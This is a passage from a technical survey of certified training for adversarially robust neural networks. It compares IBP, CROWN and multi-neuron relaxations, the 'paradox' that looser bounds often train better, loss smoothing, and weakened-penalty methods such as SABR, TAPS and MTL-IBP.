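is 0 up to $x = 0.9$, rises to 1 at $x = 1.1$ and then stays there. The inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0 and the outer one everything above 1, so IBP is exact on $\phi$. For the network $1 - 2\phi(x) - 2\phi(-x)$, IBP certifies all three points at radius 0.9, because both copies of $\phi$ are constant on each of the three intervals. The same design works for any fixed radius $r$ below 1 if the network changes from 1 to $-1$ within a gap of width $2(1 - r)$. Its slope there is $1/(1 - r)$, which grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. Each radius has its own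 network, but no single network works for all of them.

For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit, which holds even at a fixed radius. If points with alternating labels are spaced 2 apart and the radius $\alpha$ is at most 1, IBP cannot certify $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more of them for any such network. At radius ½, for example, nine points are too many. A network with one hidden layer can still classify any number of these points robustly, but IBP cannot prove its robustness once the number reaches this limit.

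Mirman and colleagues present their results as explaining the gap on CIFAR-10 between the best certified accuracy, then about 60%, and the best ordinary accuracy, then above 95%. The three-point theorem supports this only weakly, because it requires certificates up to the radius at which the balls of differently labelled points touch. If the balls are separated, as at radius 0.9 in the example, the theorem does not rule out an IBP-certifiable network. The theorem for one hidden layer does apply at smaller radii, but image classifiers have more layers.

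### Exact bounds for single-neuron and multi-neuron relaxations

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked the same question about other bounds. They considered continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, the functions ReLU networks can compute. For each type of bound, they asked which of these functions can be computed by at least one network for which the bound is exact on every input box. The table combines their answers with later work on multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several neurons of a layer together.

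| Bound | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | $\max(x, y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No | No |
| CROWN-type linear bounds | Yes | Yes | Left open | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Left open | No |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

IBP can give tight bounds for monotone functions of one input because they are sums of ramps like $\phi$. It cannot do so for $|x|$, which is convex but takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$.

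The column for $\max(x, y)$ is more surprising, since the exact range of this function on a box is trivial to compute. The function never decreases, so its extremes are at the lowest and highest corners. The proof that the triangle fails uses the fact that a finite network has finitely many linear pieces, so near some point on the diagonal $x = y$, every ReLU either does not switch or switches exactly on the diagonal. Baader and colleagues show that in such a region the whole network can be replaced by $y + \text{ReLU}(x - y)$, up to shifting and scaling, without making the triangle bound any looser. But the bound on this small network is too loose, with an upper limit of 1.5 instead of 1 on the box $[0, 1]^2$. Extra layers or neurons therefore cannot make the bound exact on every box.

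Tighter bounds can also be exact for more of the networks that compute the same function. A convex function of one input with several kinks can be written as a linear term plus one ReLU per kink, and each ReLU can face left or right. The triangle bound is exact for every combination of directions, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra kink. A linear bound that always uses zero as the lower line is exact for only one network of this type. This suggests that training on a looser bound restricts the weights more, even when the bound still allows the same function. Baader and colleagues expect that tighter bounds could give better networks if training can find those networks.

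Multi-neuron relaxations can be exact on $\max(x, y)$ because they use the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing every combination of inputs and ReLU output that can occur. The network's output is linear in the inputs and the ReLU output, and a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull.

They are not exact on every network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first layer and its ReLUs map a square of inputs to a set that contains the points $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ but not their midpoint, $(1, 1)$. The remaining layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The true minimum is 1, but a convex relaxation of the first part must include the midpoint, where the value is 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 increases the error from 1 to 1,000.

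The result also holds for relaxations that treat several consecutive layers together, as long as those layers make up less than a fixed fraction of the network, because inserting enough layers that do nothing separates the two halves of the example again. A verifier that must give a definite answer for every network therefore has to split the problem into cases, as α,β-CROWN does, rather than rely on a convex relaxation alone.

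The same paper proves that every continuous piecewise-linear function has some network on which a multi-neuron relaxation is exact for a given input region. The proof clips the output to its exact range on that region, so building the network requires knowing the range in advance. Clipping also works for IBP on a single region. On the unit square, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(m))$ with $m = y + \text{ReLU}(x - y)$ computes $\max(x, y)$, and IBP returns exactly $[0, 1]$. On the smaller square $[0, 1/2]^2$, IBP still returns $[0, 1]$, although the maximum there is at most $1/2$. The impossibility results for $\max(x, y)$ rule out a single network with exact bounds on every box.

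### Approximating any function with certifiable networks

If a small error is acceptable, ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function and still have nearly tight IBP bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error $e > 0$, there is a finite ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region are within $e$ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. According to Mirman and colleagues, later work showed that two hidden layers are enough. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends the idea to networks that use floating-point arithmetic, as real ones do.

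This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because they require exact bounds or certificates at every radius up to the limit. An error of $e$ does not affect the certificate where the margin is larger than $e$, but the margin goes to zero near the decision boundary. In the three-point example, any fixed radius below 1 keeps the balls away from the boundary, and a suitable network exists.

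IBP therefore need not reduce accuracy at a fixed radius. Suppose the data have two classes and balls of radius $\epsilon$ around differently labelled points never touch. Then some continuous margin function is at least 1 on every ball around a correctly labelled point. The theorem with $e = ½$ gives a network that classifies all these points correctly and that IBP can certify at every one of them. However, the network may have to be very large or very steep, and the theorem does not cover new data. The sign condition and the experiments on width concern networks of a given size, where restricting the weights does reduce accuracy.

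The theorem also does not provide a practical way to find such a network. Mirman and colleagues report a result by Zi Wang and colleagues that converting arbitrary networks into a form that IBP can analyse is NP-hard. Exact verification is NP-hard, and a fast conversion would make it easy, since one could convert any network and then run IBP on the result. Certified training is a different task because the function is not fixed in advance and can be chosen along with the network. Mao and colleagues cite a more encouraging theorem for this task, by Yihan Wang, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, which shows that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough.

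## Experiments on whether tighter bounds train better networks

The simplest prediction of the regularisation view is that a tighter bound trains a better network, because with less slack the network should lose less accuracy. Experiments contradict this at large perturbation radii, where IBP, the loosest bound in common use, often produces the networks with the highest certified accuracy. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, measured the effect for five bounds and looked for its causes.

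### Five bounds compared

The five bounds were IBP, Wong and Kolter's bound, CROWN, CROWN-IBP with $\beta = 1$ throughout, and hBox. hBox tracks dependencies exactly through linear layers and stable ReLUs, but gives each unstable ReLU the interval from 0 to $u$, as IBP does.

Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness on a convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training. They tried to certify the test images at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07, then used the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius as the tightness score. Accuracy is in percent, so IBP's score of 0.73 corresponds to an average certified radius of about 0.0073.

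They then trained networks with each bound and certified each network with the bound used to train it. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The dense networks had five layers, and the convolutional networks had three, except on CIFAR-10, where they had four. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Bound | Tightness | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | Fashion, dense | Fashion, conv. | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
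|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP has the highest certified accuracy in five of the six settings, but some of its leads are within the variation between runs. Its 74.0% on the dense MNIST network is the best of ten runs, and their average of 70.7% is about the same as the result of the single CROWN-IBP run. On the convolutional MNIST network, the worst of ten IBP runs reached 85.0%, well above the results for all three linear bounds.

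Jovanović and colleagues also report that the effect rarely appears at small radii. On the dense MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, Wong and Kolter's bound gave 92.5% and IBP gave 89.5%.

### Better weights that training missed

Tight bounds might give worse training results because they over-regularise the network, as Zhang and colleagues suspected, or because they create a loss that is hard to minimise. hBox never gives a looser bound than IBP, so it certifies at least as many images at the weights where IBP certifies the most. The best weights for hBox are therefore at least as good as the best weights for IBP. Training with hBox still gave worse results, which suggests that its loss was hard to minimise and gradient descent did not find the better weights.

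A similar check is possible for the other bounds, because Jovanović and colleagues certified every trained network with all five. These are the results for the convolutional MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.3$:

| Bound used to certify | Network trained with the same bound | Best network trained another way |
|---|---|---|
| hBox | 83.7% | 86.8% (IBP) |
| CROWN-IBP, $\beta = 1$ | 75.4% | 78.0% (CROWN-IBP, $\beta$ falling to 0) |
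| CROWN | 70.2% | 74.0% (Wong and Kolter) |
| Wong and Kolter | 69.8% | 65.2% (CROWN) |

hBox, CROWN-IBP and CROWN each certify more images on a network that another method trained, so training with these bounds missed better weights. The figures give no such evidence for Wong and Kolter's bound, whose low accuracy could come from the bound itself. The comparison is indirect, because it uses test accuracy while training minimises a loss on other images. The headings for CROWN and for Wong and Kolter's bound also appear to be swapped in the original table, but the conclusion for both bounds is the same either way.

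### Continuity

A bound is continuous if a small change in the weights can change it only slightly. Jovanović and colleagues use a network with a single weight $w$ to show how CROWN fails this test:

$$y = 1 + \text{ReLU}(x + w), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

For $w$ between $-1$ and 1, the true minimum of $y$ is 1, and IBP returns 1. CROWN's lower line for the ReLU has slope 0 for $w \le 0$, which also gives 1, and slope 1 for $w > 0$, which gives $w$. CROWN's lower bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes zero, although the network has hardly changed.

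If $y$ is the margin of a two-class classifier, the upper-bound loss jumps from 0.31 to 0.69 at this point, and the whole increase is slack. The gradient does not reflect this jump. When $w$ is just above zero, gradient descent would increase it, although a tiny decrease would restore the limit of 1.

hBox has jumps for a different reason. Consider the difference between two identical neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x + w) - \text{ReLU}(x + w)$, which is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox bounds them independently and returns a lower limit of $-(1 + w)$, which approaches $-2$ as $w$ approaches 1. At $w = 1$ both neurons become always on, hBox cancels them exactly, and the limit jumps to 0. IBP avoids the jump only because it never cancels them and keeps returning $-2$.

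IBP and the Wong and Kolter bound are both continuous for every ReLU network. In the Wong and Kolter bound, the slope $u/(u - \ell)$ tends to 1 as a neuron becomes always on and to 0 as it becomes always off, so the bound does not jump when a neuron changes between unstable and stable.

### Sensitivity

A continuous bound can still have a complicated shape. In the one-weight network, Wong and Kolter's slope is $k = (1 + w)/2$ and the lowest input to the ReLU is $w - 1$, so for $w$ between $-1$ and 1 the limit is

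$$1 + \frac{(1 + w)(w - 1)}{2} = \frac{1 + w^2}{2}.$$

This curve has a valley at $w = 0$, whereas IBP's limit consists of straight pieces. The curvature comes from multiplying two quantities that both depend on $w$. Deeper networks multiply many more such quantities.

Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by moving the first layer's weights a distance $t$ along the gradient, writing the output limits as ratios of polynomials in $t$, and taking the highest degree that can occur. This degree is 1 for IBP and hBox at any depth. For a network with three linear layers of width 100, their formulas give 20,100 for CROWN-IBP and 60,000 for both CROWN and Wong and Kolter's bound.

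These degrees are worst-case upper limits, and a high-degree function can be almost linear over one training step. The paper also shows a small network on which gradient descent gets stuck at a poor local optimum with Wong and Kolter's bound but not with IBP. Jovanović and colleagues chose this network from a set of random ones because it illustrated the problem best, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

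### Modifying the bounds

If jumps and high sensitivity cause the paradox, removing them should help. Jovanović and colleagues built variants of the bounds from different upper and lower lines, but none trained better MNIST networks than IBP. Improving one property usually harmed another. For example, always using slope 1 for CROWN's lower line removes the switch between slopes but creates a new jump when an always-off neuron becomes unstable, because the neuron's lower limit changes from 0 to $\ell$. Using the same line for always-off neurons removes that jump but makes the bound much looser. Both variants trained worse networks than CROWN.

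They also tried loosening IBP's bounds. One variant widens every interval by a constant $\omega$ on each side before each ReLU. Another widens it by an amount that varies between 0 and $\omega$ in a sawtooth pattern with $F$ jumps per unit. The sawtooth variant is tighter but discontinuous. The table shows certified accuracy on the convolutional MNIST network for $\omega = 2$, averaged over four runs.

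| Widening | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Constant | 73.4% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 1$ | 78.3% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 10$ | 75.6% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 100$ | 68.0% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 300$ | 24.9% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 1000$ | 11.3% |

The extra tightness outweighs the discontinuity when there are few jumps, but with many jumps training collapses to about the accuracy of a constant prediction. Tightness is roughly the same for every $F$, so this comparison isolates the effect of continuity better than comparing CROWN with IBP. However, $F$ also changes the slope between jumps, where the widened limits move $1 + \omega F$ times as fast as the original ones, or about 200 times as fast for $F = 100$. The steep slopes may explain part of the collapse.

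### Smoothness of the loss surface

*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) measured the loss surface during training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. While $\epsilon$ was still small, the tighter bounds had lower losses: 0.85 for Wong and Kolter's bound, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP with $\beta = 1$ and 1.64 for IBP. By the time $\epsilon$ reached its target, IBP had the lowest loss. While $\epsilon$ was rising, the loss varied more along the gradient direction with the linear bounds than with IBP, and the gradient changed more from one step to the next.

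They also derived an upper limit on how much the gradient can change in a step, with terms for the effective weights $\hat w$ of the linear bound and for how quickly these weights change during training. IBP replaces each ReLU with constants, so its $\hat w$ is zero and those terms vanish. A smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee smaller changes, though the measurements also suggest that the gradient changes less under IBP. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes a Lipschitz-continuous loss, which excludes hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP.

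Lee and colleagues designed a bound that is both tight and smooth. It works like CROWN-IBP, but starts with random slopes for the lower lines of unstable ReLUs and takes one gradient step to tighten the bound. Most slopes end at zero, which makes the loss smoother. Setting all of them to zero also gave a smooth loss, but the bound was looser and the results were worse. The table gives certified accuracy for a small CIFAR-10 network trained and certified with the same bound in each case.

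| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP, $\beta = 1$ | Wong and Kolter | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
| 6/255 | 31.21% | 28.96% | 30.97% | 33.10% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

Wong and Kolter's bound does about seven points better than IBP at the smallest radius but worse from 6/255 upwards. The new bound is best at every radius except 2/255. On a deeper network at 8/255, however, it reached only 31.56%, compared with the 33.06% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for CROWN-IBP with $\beta$ falling from 1 to 0. Lee and colleagues attribute that schedule's success to the smoother IBP loss, which gradually takes over as $\epsilon$ grows.

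Which method does better still depends on the radius when training is better tuned and the verifier is complete. In the *CTBENCH* benchmark, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with both methods. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP scored higher at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but lower at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%).

### Smoothing the loss with noise on the weights

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the tight bound and smoothed the loss instead. They replace the loss at weights $\theta$ with its average over nearby weights:

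$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb E_{\eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \eta)\big].$$

Unlike randomised smoothing, Gaussian loss smoothing adds noise to the network's weights, and only during training. Balauca and colleagues proved that the smoothed loss has no jumps and is infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast. Smoothing also makes local minima shallower, but too much removes the useful minima as well. On a small network, noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.00005$ removed a bad minimum of the CROWN loss, while $\sigma = 0.0005$ made the loss almost flat.

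Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the experiments tested two approximations. One, PGPE, uses no gradients. It draws random changes to the weights, computes the loss after adding and after subtracting each change, and moves the weights according to the differences. With 256 loss evaluations per step, it explores only 128 directions, which is few even for a network with 5,000 weights.

The table compares ordinary gradient training with PGPE on small three-layer networks. A complete verifier computed the certified accuracies.

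| Dataset and radius | IBP, gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, gradient | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, as the regularisation view predicts. But part of the reversal comes from IBP losing three to four points under PGPE, and ordinary IBP training is still the best of the four at both large radii. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, so smoothing was not the only change.

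Because PGPE needs no gradients, it also works with bounds that are not differentiable. On an MNIST network with only 1,100 weights, training with α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes of the lower lines, gave 85.15%, compared with 85.00% for CROWN and 82.46% for ordinary IBP training. PGPE takes a great deal of compute. With CROWN, it took 3.6 GPU-hours per epoch on the three-layer MNIST network, or about 540 GPU-hours for the full 150 epochs.

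The other approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the gradients at two noisy copies of the weights, which takes only twice the compute of training with CROWN. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't reliably follow the smoothed loss when the original has jumps. In the one-weight network, for example, the jump gives the smoothed CROWN limit a slope of about $-3.5$ at $w = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, but the average gradient misses the jump and is $+0.5$. Any improvement from RGS may therefore have causes other than the removal of jumps.

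RGS made larger networks possible. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP mixes an attack loss with the IBP loss.

| Training | Five layers, 281,000 weights | Five layers, 1.25 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 45.36% | not reported |
| MTL-IBP | 53.81% | 56.36% |
| CROWN | 53.16% | not reported |
| CROWN with RGS | 54.91% | 59.34% |

Without smoothing, CROWN is almost eight points ahead of IBP on the smaller network, and RGS adds less than two points. The paradox does not appear here, so most of the gain comes from the tighter bound.

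IBP training took one GPU-hour for this network, whereas CROWN with RGS took about 350 GPU-hours, or 2.2 per epoch. Balauca and colleagues did not have the compute to train the usual seven-layer network, which has 17 million weights. On that network, MTL-IBP reaches 64.41% in *CTBENCH*, so the best result at this radius still comes from an IBP-based method.

At 8/255, the five-layer network reached a certified accuracy of only 25.25% when trained using CROWN with RGS, compared with 29.12% using IBP. Most of this shortfall was in robustness itself, because the CROWN-trained network's accuracy under attack was only 25.93%, and even a perfect verifier could not have certified more than that. Balauca and colleagues instead suggest that large radii require stronger regularisation than CROWN provides to make a network certifiable.

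Starting from IBP-trained weights worked better. Further training with CROWN and RGS raised certified accuracy from 29.12% to 29.25% on CIFAR-10, and from 87.71% to 88.69% on MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3. This fits the idea that training with tight bounds has trouble reaching good weights from a poor start. Balauca and colleagues do not report a comparison with the same amount of extra IBP training, which might have produced similar gains.

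### The size and shape of the penalty

Melis and colleagues describe IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also builds on IBP and attributes the success of the loosest bounds to their smoothness and continuity. Its method adds a term that pulls the network's internal features towards those of an adversarially trained network.

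Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, change how training uses a tighter bound. They enclose the possible outputs in a zonotope, a set that captures some of the dependencies IBP ignores. Earlier methods used such a set only to find the worst output and computed a single gradient from it. Koller and colleagues compute a different gradient for each possible output, so training can shrink the whole set directly. They report performance competitive with other robust training methods.

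The regularisation view predicts the effect of the penalty's size, but optimisation also depends on its shape. Replacing IBP with CROWN changes the penalty's size, its shape and which weights it favours. Smoothing changes the shape while keeping the bound fixed, but the smoothing methods PGPE and RGS each alter the optimiser in other ways. Balauca and colleagues say it is unknown whether discontinuity, non-smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

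A more direct test would start every method from the same weights and measure whether each reaches the lowest training loss possible under its own bound. Without this test, a poor result for a tight bound may be due to the weights that gradient descent found, and it does not rule out that a tighter bound would help with a better optimiser.

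## Experiments that weaken the penalty

Keeping IBP but using less of it tests over-regularisation more directly than switching to a tighter bound. If the IBP penalty is too strong, clean accuracy should recover as the penalty's share of the loss falls. Certified accuracy may rise too, as long as the network remains easy enough to verify. Several methods test this by starting from adversarial training and adding a limited amount of IBP.

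### IBP-R: a penalty on unstable neurons

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, use IBP only to find out which neurons are unstable. Their method, IBP-R, minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda \sum_{j} \tfrac12\, u_j |\ell_j|,$$

plus a small $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights. The sum runs over the unstable ReLUs, and IBP supplies the limits $\ell_j$ and $u_j$. Each term is the area of that ReLU's relaxation triangle. The attack searches a ball at least 1.6 times as wide as the one the verifier will check, because a network is easier to verify when it is robust with room to spare. One version drops the area term for any training image on which the attack succeeds, since a verifier is unlikely to prove robustness there anyway.

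The area term excludes much of the slack that IBP training penalises. In both networks that compute $2x_1$, every hidden neuron is always on, so the term is zero with or without the cancellation. IBP-R therefore leaves that slack in place and instead reduces the slack of the triangle relaxation that the final verifier uses.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R reached 78.19% clean and 61.97% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for the IBP training of Shi and colleagues, which used a network with eight times as many weights. At 8/255, IBP-R still had higher clean accuracy (51.43% against 48.28%) but lower certified accuracy (27.87% against 34.42%). Its smaller network may explain part of the shortfall in certified accuracy.

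### SABR: IBP on a smaller box

*Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR, which applies IBP to a small part of the ball. An attack first finds an input with a high loss. Training then places a box of radius $\rho\epsilon$ around that input, shifts the box if necessary to fit inside the ball, and computes the IBP loss for this box alone. A box ratio of $\rho = 1$ gives IBP training, and $\rho = 0$ gives adversarial training.

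The network that computes $2x_1$ with cancellation shows how a smaller box reduces the slack in the IBP bound. At $(0.5, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the true worst margin is 0.8 and the IBP bound is 0.6. The attack lowers $x_1$ to 0.4, so the small box is centred at $x_1 = 0.4 + 0.1\rho$, where the margin is $0.8 + 0.2\rho$. IBP subtracts $0.4\rho$, giving a bound of $0.8 - 0.2\rho$. The bound is therefore too low by $0.2\rho$, which is proportional to the size of the box.

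For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the box by a constant factor after every ReLU, which weakens the penalty further. The paper reported higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods, by almost 3% each on TinyImageNet.

### TAPS: IBP for the early layers only

IBP's error grows with depth, so *TAPS* (2023) stops the interval arithmetic partway through the network. IBP bounds the outputs of the early layers, and these bounds form a box of hidden values. An attack then searches the box for the point that produces the worst output from the later layers. IBP overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. Because the attacked point depends on the limits of the box, a "gradient connector" can pass the gradient back through those limits and train both parts together.

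The earlier toy network computes $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, then $y = 2 - h$, and outputs $y + h$. The output is always 2, but IBP returns $[0, 4]$ when both inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$. If IBP stops after the ReLU, it gives $h$ the range $[0, 2]$. An attack on the remaining layers then finds an output of 2 for every $h$ in that range, so the resulting bound is exact. The STAPS variant starts from SABR's small box instead of the full ball.

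### MTL-IBP: the same identity with a different base

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) mixes the two losses directly. Its MTL-IBP loss is

$$(1 - \alpha) L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}} \;=\; L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,(L_{\text{IBP}} - L_{\text{attack}}).$$

This has the form $L + \lambda R$, with the adversarial loss as the base in place of the ordinary loss. The new penalty again has two parts:

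$$L_{\text{IBP}} - L_{\text{attack}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{worst case}} - L_{\text{attack}})}_{\text{what the attack missed}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{IBP}} - L_{\text{worst case}})}_{\text{slack}}$$

In ordinary IBP training, lowering $\lambda$ weakens the penalty on true sensitivity as well as the penalty on slack. In MTL-IBP, the base loss penalises the sensitivity that the attack finds, whatever the value of $\alpha$. If the attack finds the true worst case, $\alpha$ scales only the penalty on slack. For the two builds of $2x_1$, that penalty is then 0.066 with the cancellation and zero without it.

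CC-IBP, from the same paper, mixes the margins before computing the loss. If the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, the result is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss at the same $\alpha$. Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, so it minimises $L_{\text{attack}}^{1-\alpha} L_{\text{IBP}}^{\alpha}$. The paper calls a loss "expressive" if it rises continuously from the attack loss at $\alpha = 0$ to the IBP loss at $\alpha = 1$. SABR also fits this definition, with the box ratio as its parameter. The table gives the losses for the build with cancellation when the parameter is 0.4.

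| Loss | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack, here the true worst case | 0.371 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.396 |
| CC-IBP | 0.397 |
| SABR | 0.397 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.398 |
| IBP | 0.437 |

The values are almost the same here, but the methods can behave very differently when the IBP loss is huge, as it is at the start of training a deep network.

### Why the certificates remain valid

None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound. In the build of $2x_1$ without cancellation, IBP is exact and the worst-case loss is 0.371. If a poor attack failed to move the input, its loss would be the ordinary loss of 0.313, and MTL-IBP with $\alpha = 0.4$ would give 0.336, which is below the worst-case loss. SABR can miss the worst input when it lies outside the small box, and TAPS can miss it in the later layers.

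A weaker penalty makes the network harder to verify, but the certificates remain valid because they come from the verifier and not from the training loss. In the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues found that IBP-trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had an adversarial accuracy of 56.10%, only 0.11 points above their certified accuracy. With MTL-IBP, the adversarial accuracy was 67.69% and the gap was 3.28 points. The weaker penalty left more predictions unresolved, but it raised certified accuracy by more than eight points and clean accuracy by more than 11. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by almost six points and certified accuracy by only 0.13 points.

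### Changing the size of the box

Varying SABR's box ratio changes the strength of the penalty while the perturbation radius and architecture stay fixed. In their study of propagation tightness ($\tau$), Mao and colleagues did this with a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation radius of 2/255. As they shrank the box from the full ball, $\tau$ fell sharply, and both clean and certified accuracy rose until $\tau$ dropped below 0.5, at a box ratio of 0.4. Full IBP training therefore lost clean accuracy without gaining certified accuracy.

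Moving more ReLU layers from the IBP part of STAPS to the attack part also lowered $\tau$ and raised both accuracies. The effect was smaller because STAPS with no ReLU layers in the attack part is the same as SABR, which is already a weaker form of IBP.

In distillation experiments on TinyImageNet at 1/255, Melis and colleagues lowered the coefficient of the IBP loss through eight values, from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose throughout. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped steeply once the coefficient became too small. These results fit the regularisation view well, since a useful penalty reduces accuracy when it is too strong and fails to make the network's robustness provable when it is too weak.

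Mao and colleagues then trained a three-layer network at many perturbation radii $\epsilon$, with three box ratios $\rho$. Tightness depended mainly on $\rho\epsilon$, the radius of the box that IBP propagated, and much less on $\epsilon$ itself. For example, a ratio of 0.25 at 8/255 gives the same box size as full IBP at 2/255, so the two should produce similar tightness. The pattern also held on MNIST, except at radii above 0.2. This explains how SABR can train for a large radius without the full regularisation that IBP would impose at that radius.

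The best amount of tightness still depends on the radius. For the same small network, IBP's strong regularisation lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255). At radii of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and above, higher tightness made enough additional predictions provable to raise certified accuracy.

### Tightness compared across methods

Mao and colleagues also compared training methods on one four-layer CIFAR-10 architecture. COLT, one of the methods in the table, does not use IBP. It trains the network in stages and attacks a zonotope of hidden values at each stage. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

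| Method | Clean, 2/255 | τ | Certified | Clean, 8/255 | τ | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At both radii, each row has higher tightness and lower clean accuracy than the row before it. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy with a $\tau$ of only 0.033, so nearly exact IBP bounds are unnecessary when a stronger verifier is available. At 8/255, the two methods with $\tau$ above 0.9 certify the most images.

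However, tightness doesn't account for the size of the losses. At 8/255, clean accuracy falls by 17.6 points between PGD and COLT, while $\tau$ rises only from 0.007 to 0.057. Between SABR and IBP, accuracy falls by another six points, although $\tau$ hardly changes. Some of the lost accuracy must have causes that $\tau$ doesn't measure, though differences in set-up between the papers may contribute.

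The *CTBENCH* analysis extends the comparison to newer methods with better tuning. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ranking by certified accuracy was exactly the reverse of the ranking by tightness, and the best networks had a $\tau$ close to zero. But at the large radii, networks with similar tightness differed considerably in certified accuracy, and the least tight network was not always the best.

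These comparisons between methods show only correlation, because SABR and IBP-R differ in their attacks and in what they penalise, as well as in tightness. The experiments that vary the box ratio and the IBP coefficient are interventions, so they show that a weaker penalty causes higher accuracy over part of the range. But they change $\tau$ only indirectly, through the loss, and the margins and the number of unstable neurons change too, so they don't establish that low tightness itself causes the higher accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues also found in their tuning experiments that SABR's box ratio and MTL-IBP's $\alpha$ strongly influence the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

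Some failures do not seem to depend on the choice of penalty. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the verifier could not certify 452 of the 10,000 test images for any of the networks trained with six certified training methods. If the methods failed independently, the expected number of such images would be zero. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder to certify.

### Inactive neurons

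IBP training tends to switch neurons off, so a weaker penalty might keep more of them active. Mao and colleagues measured the share of neurons that a clean input activates in the *CTBENCH* networks. In an MNIST network with ordinary training, the share was 43%.

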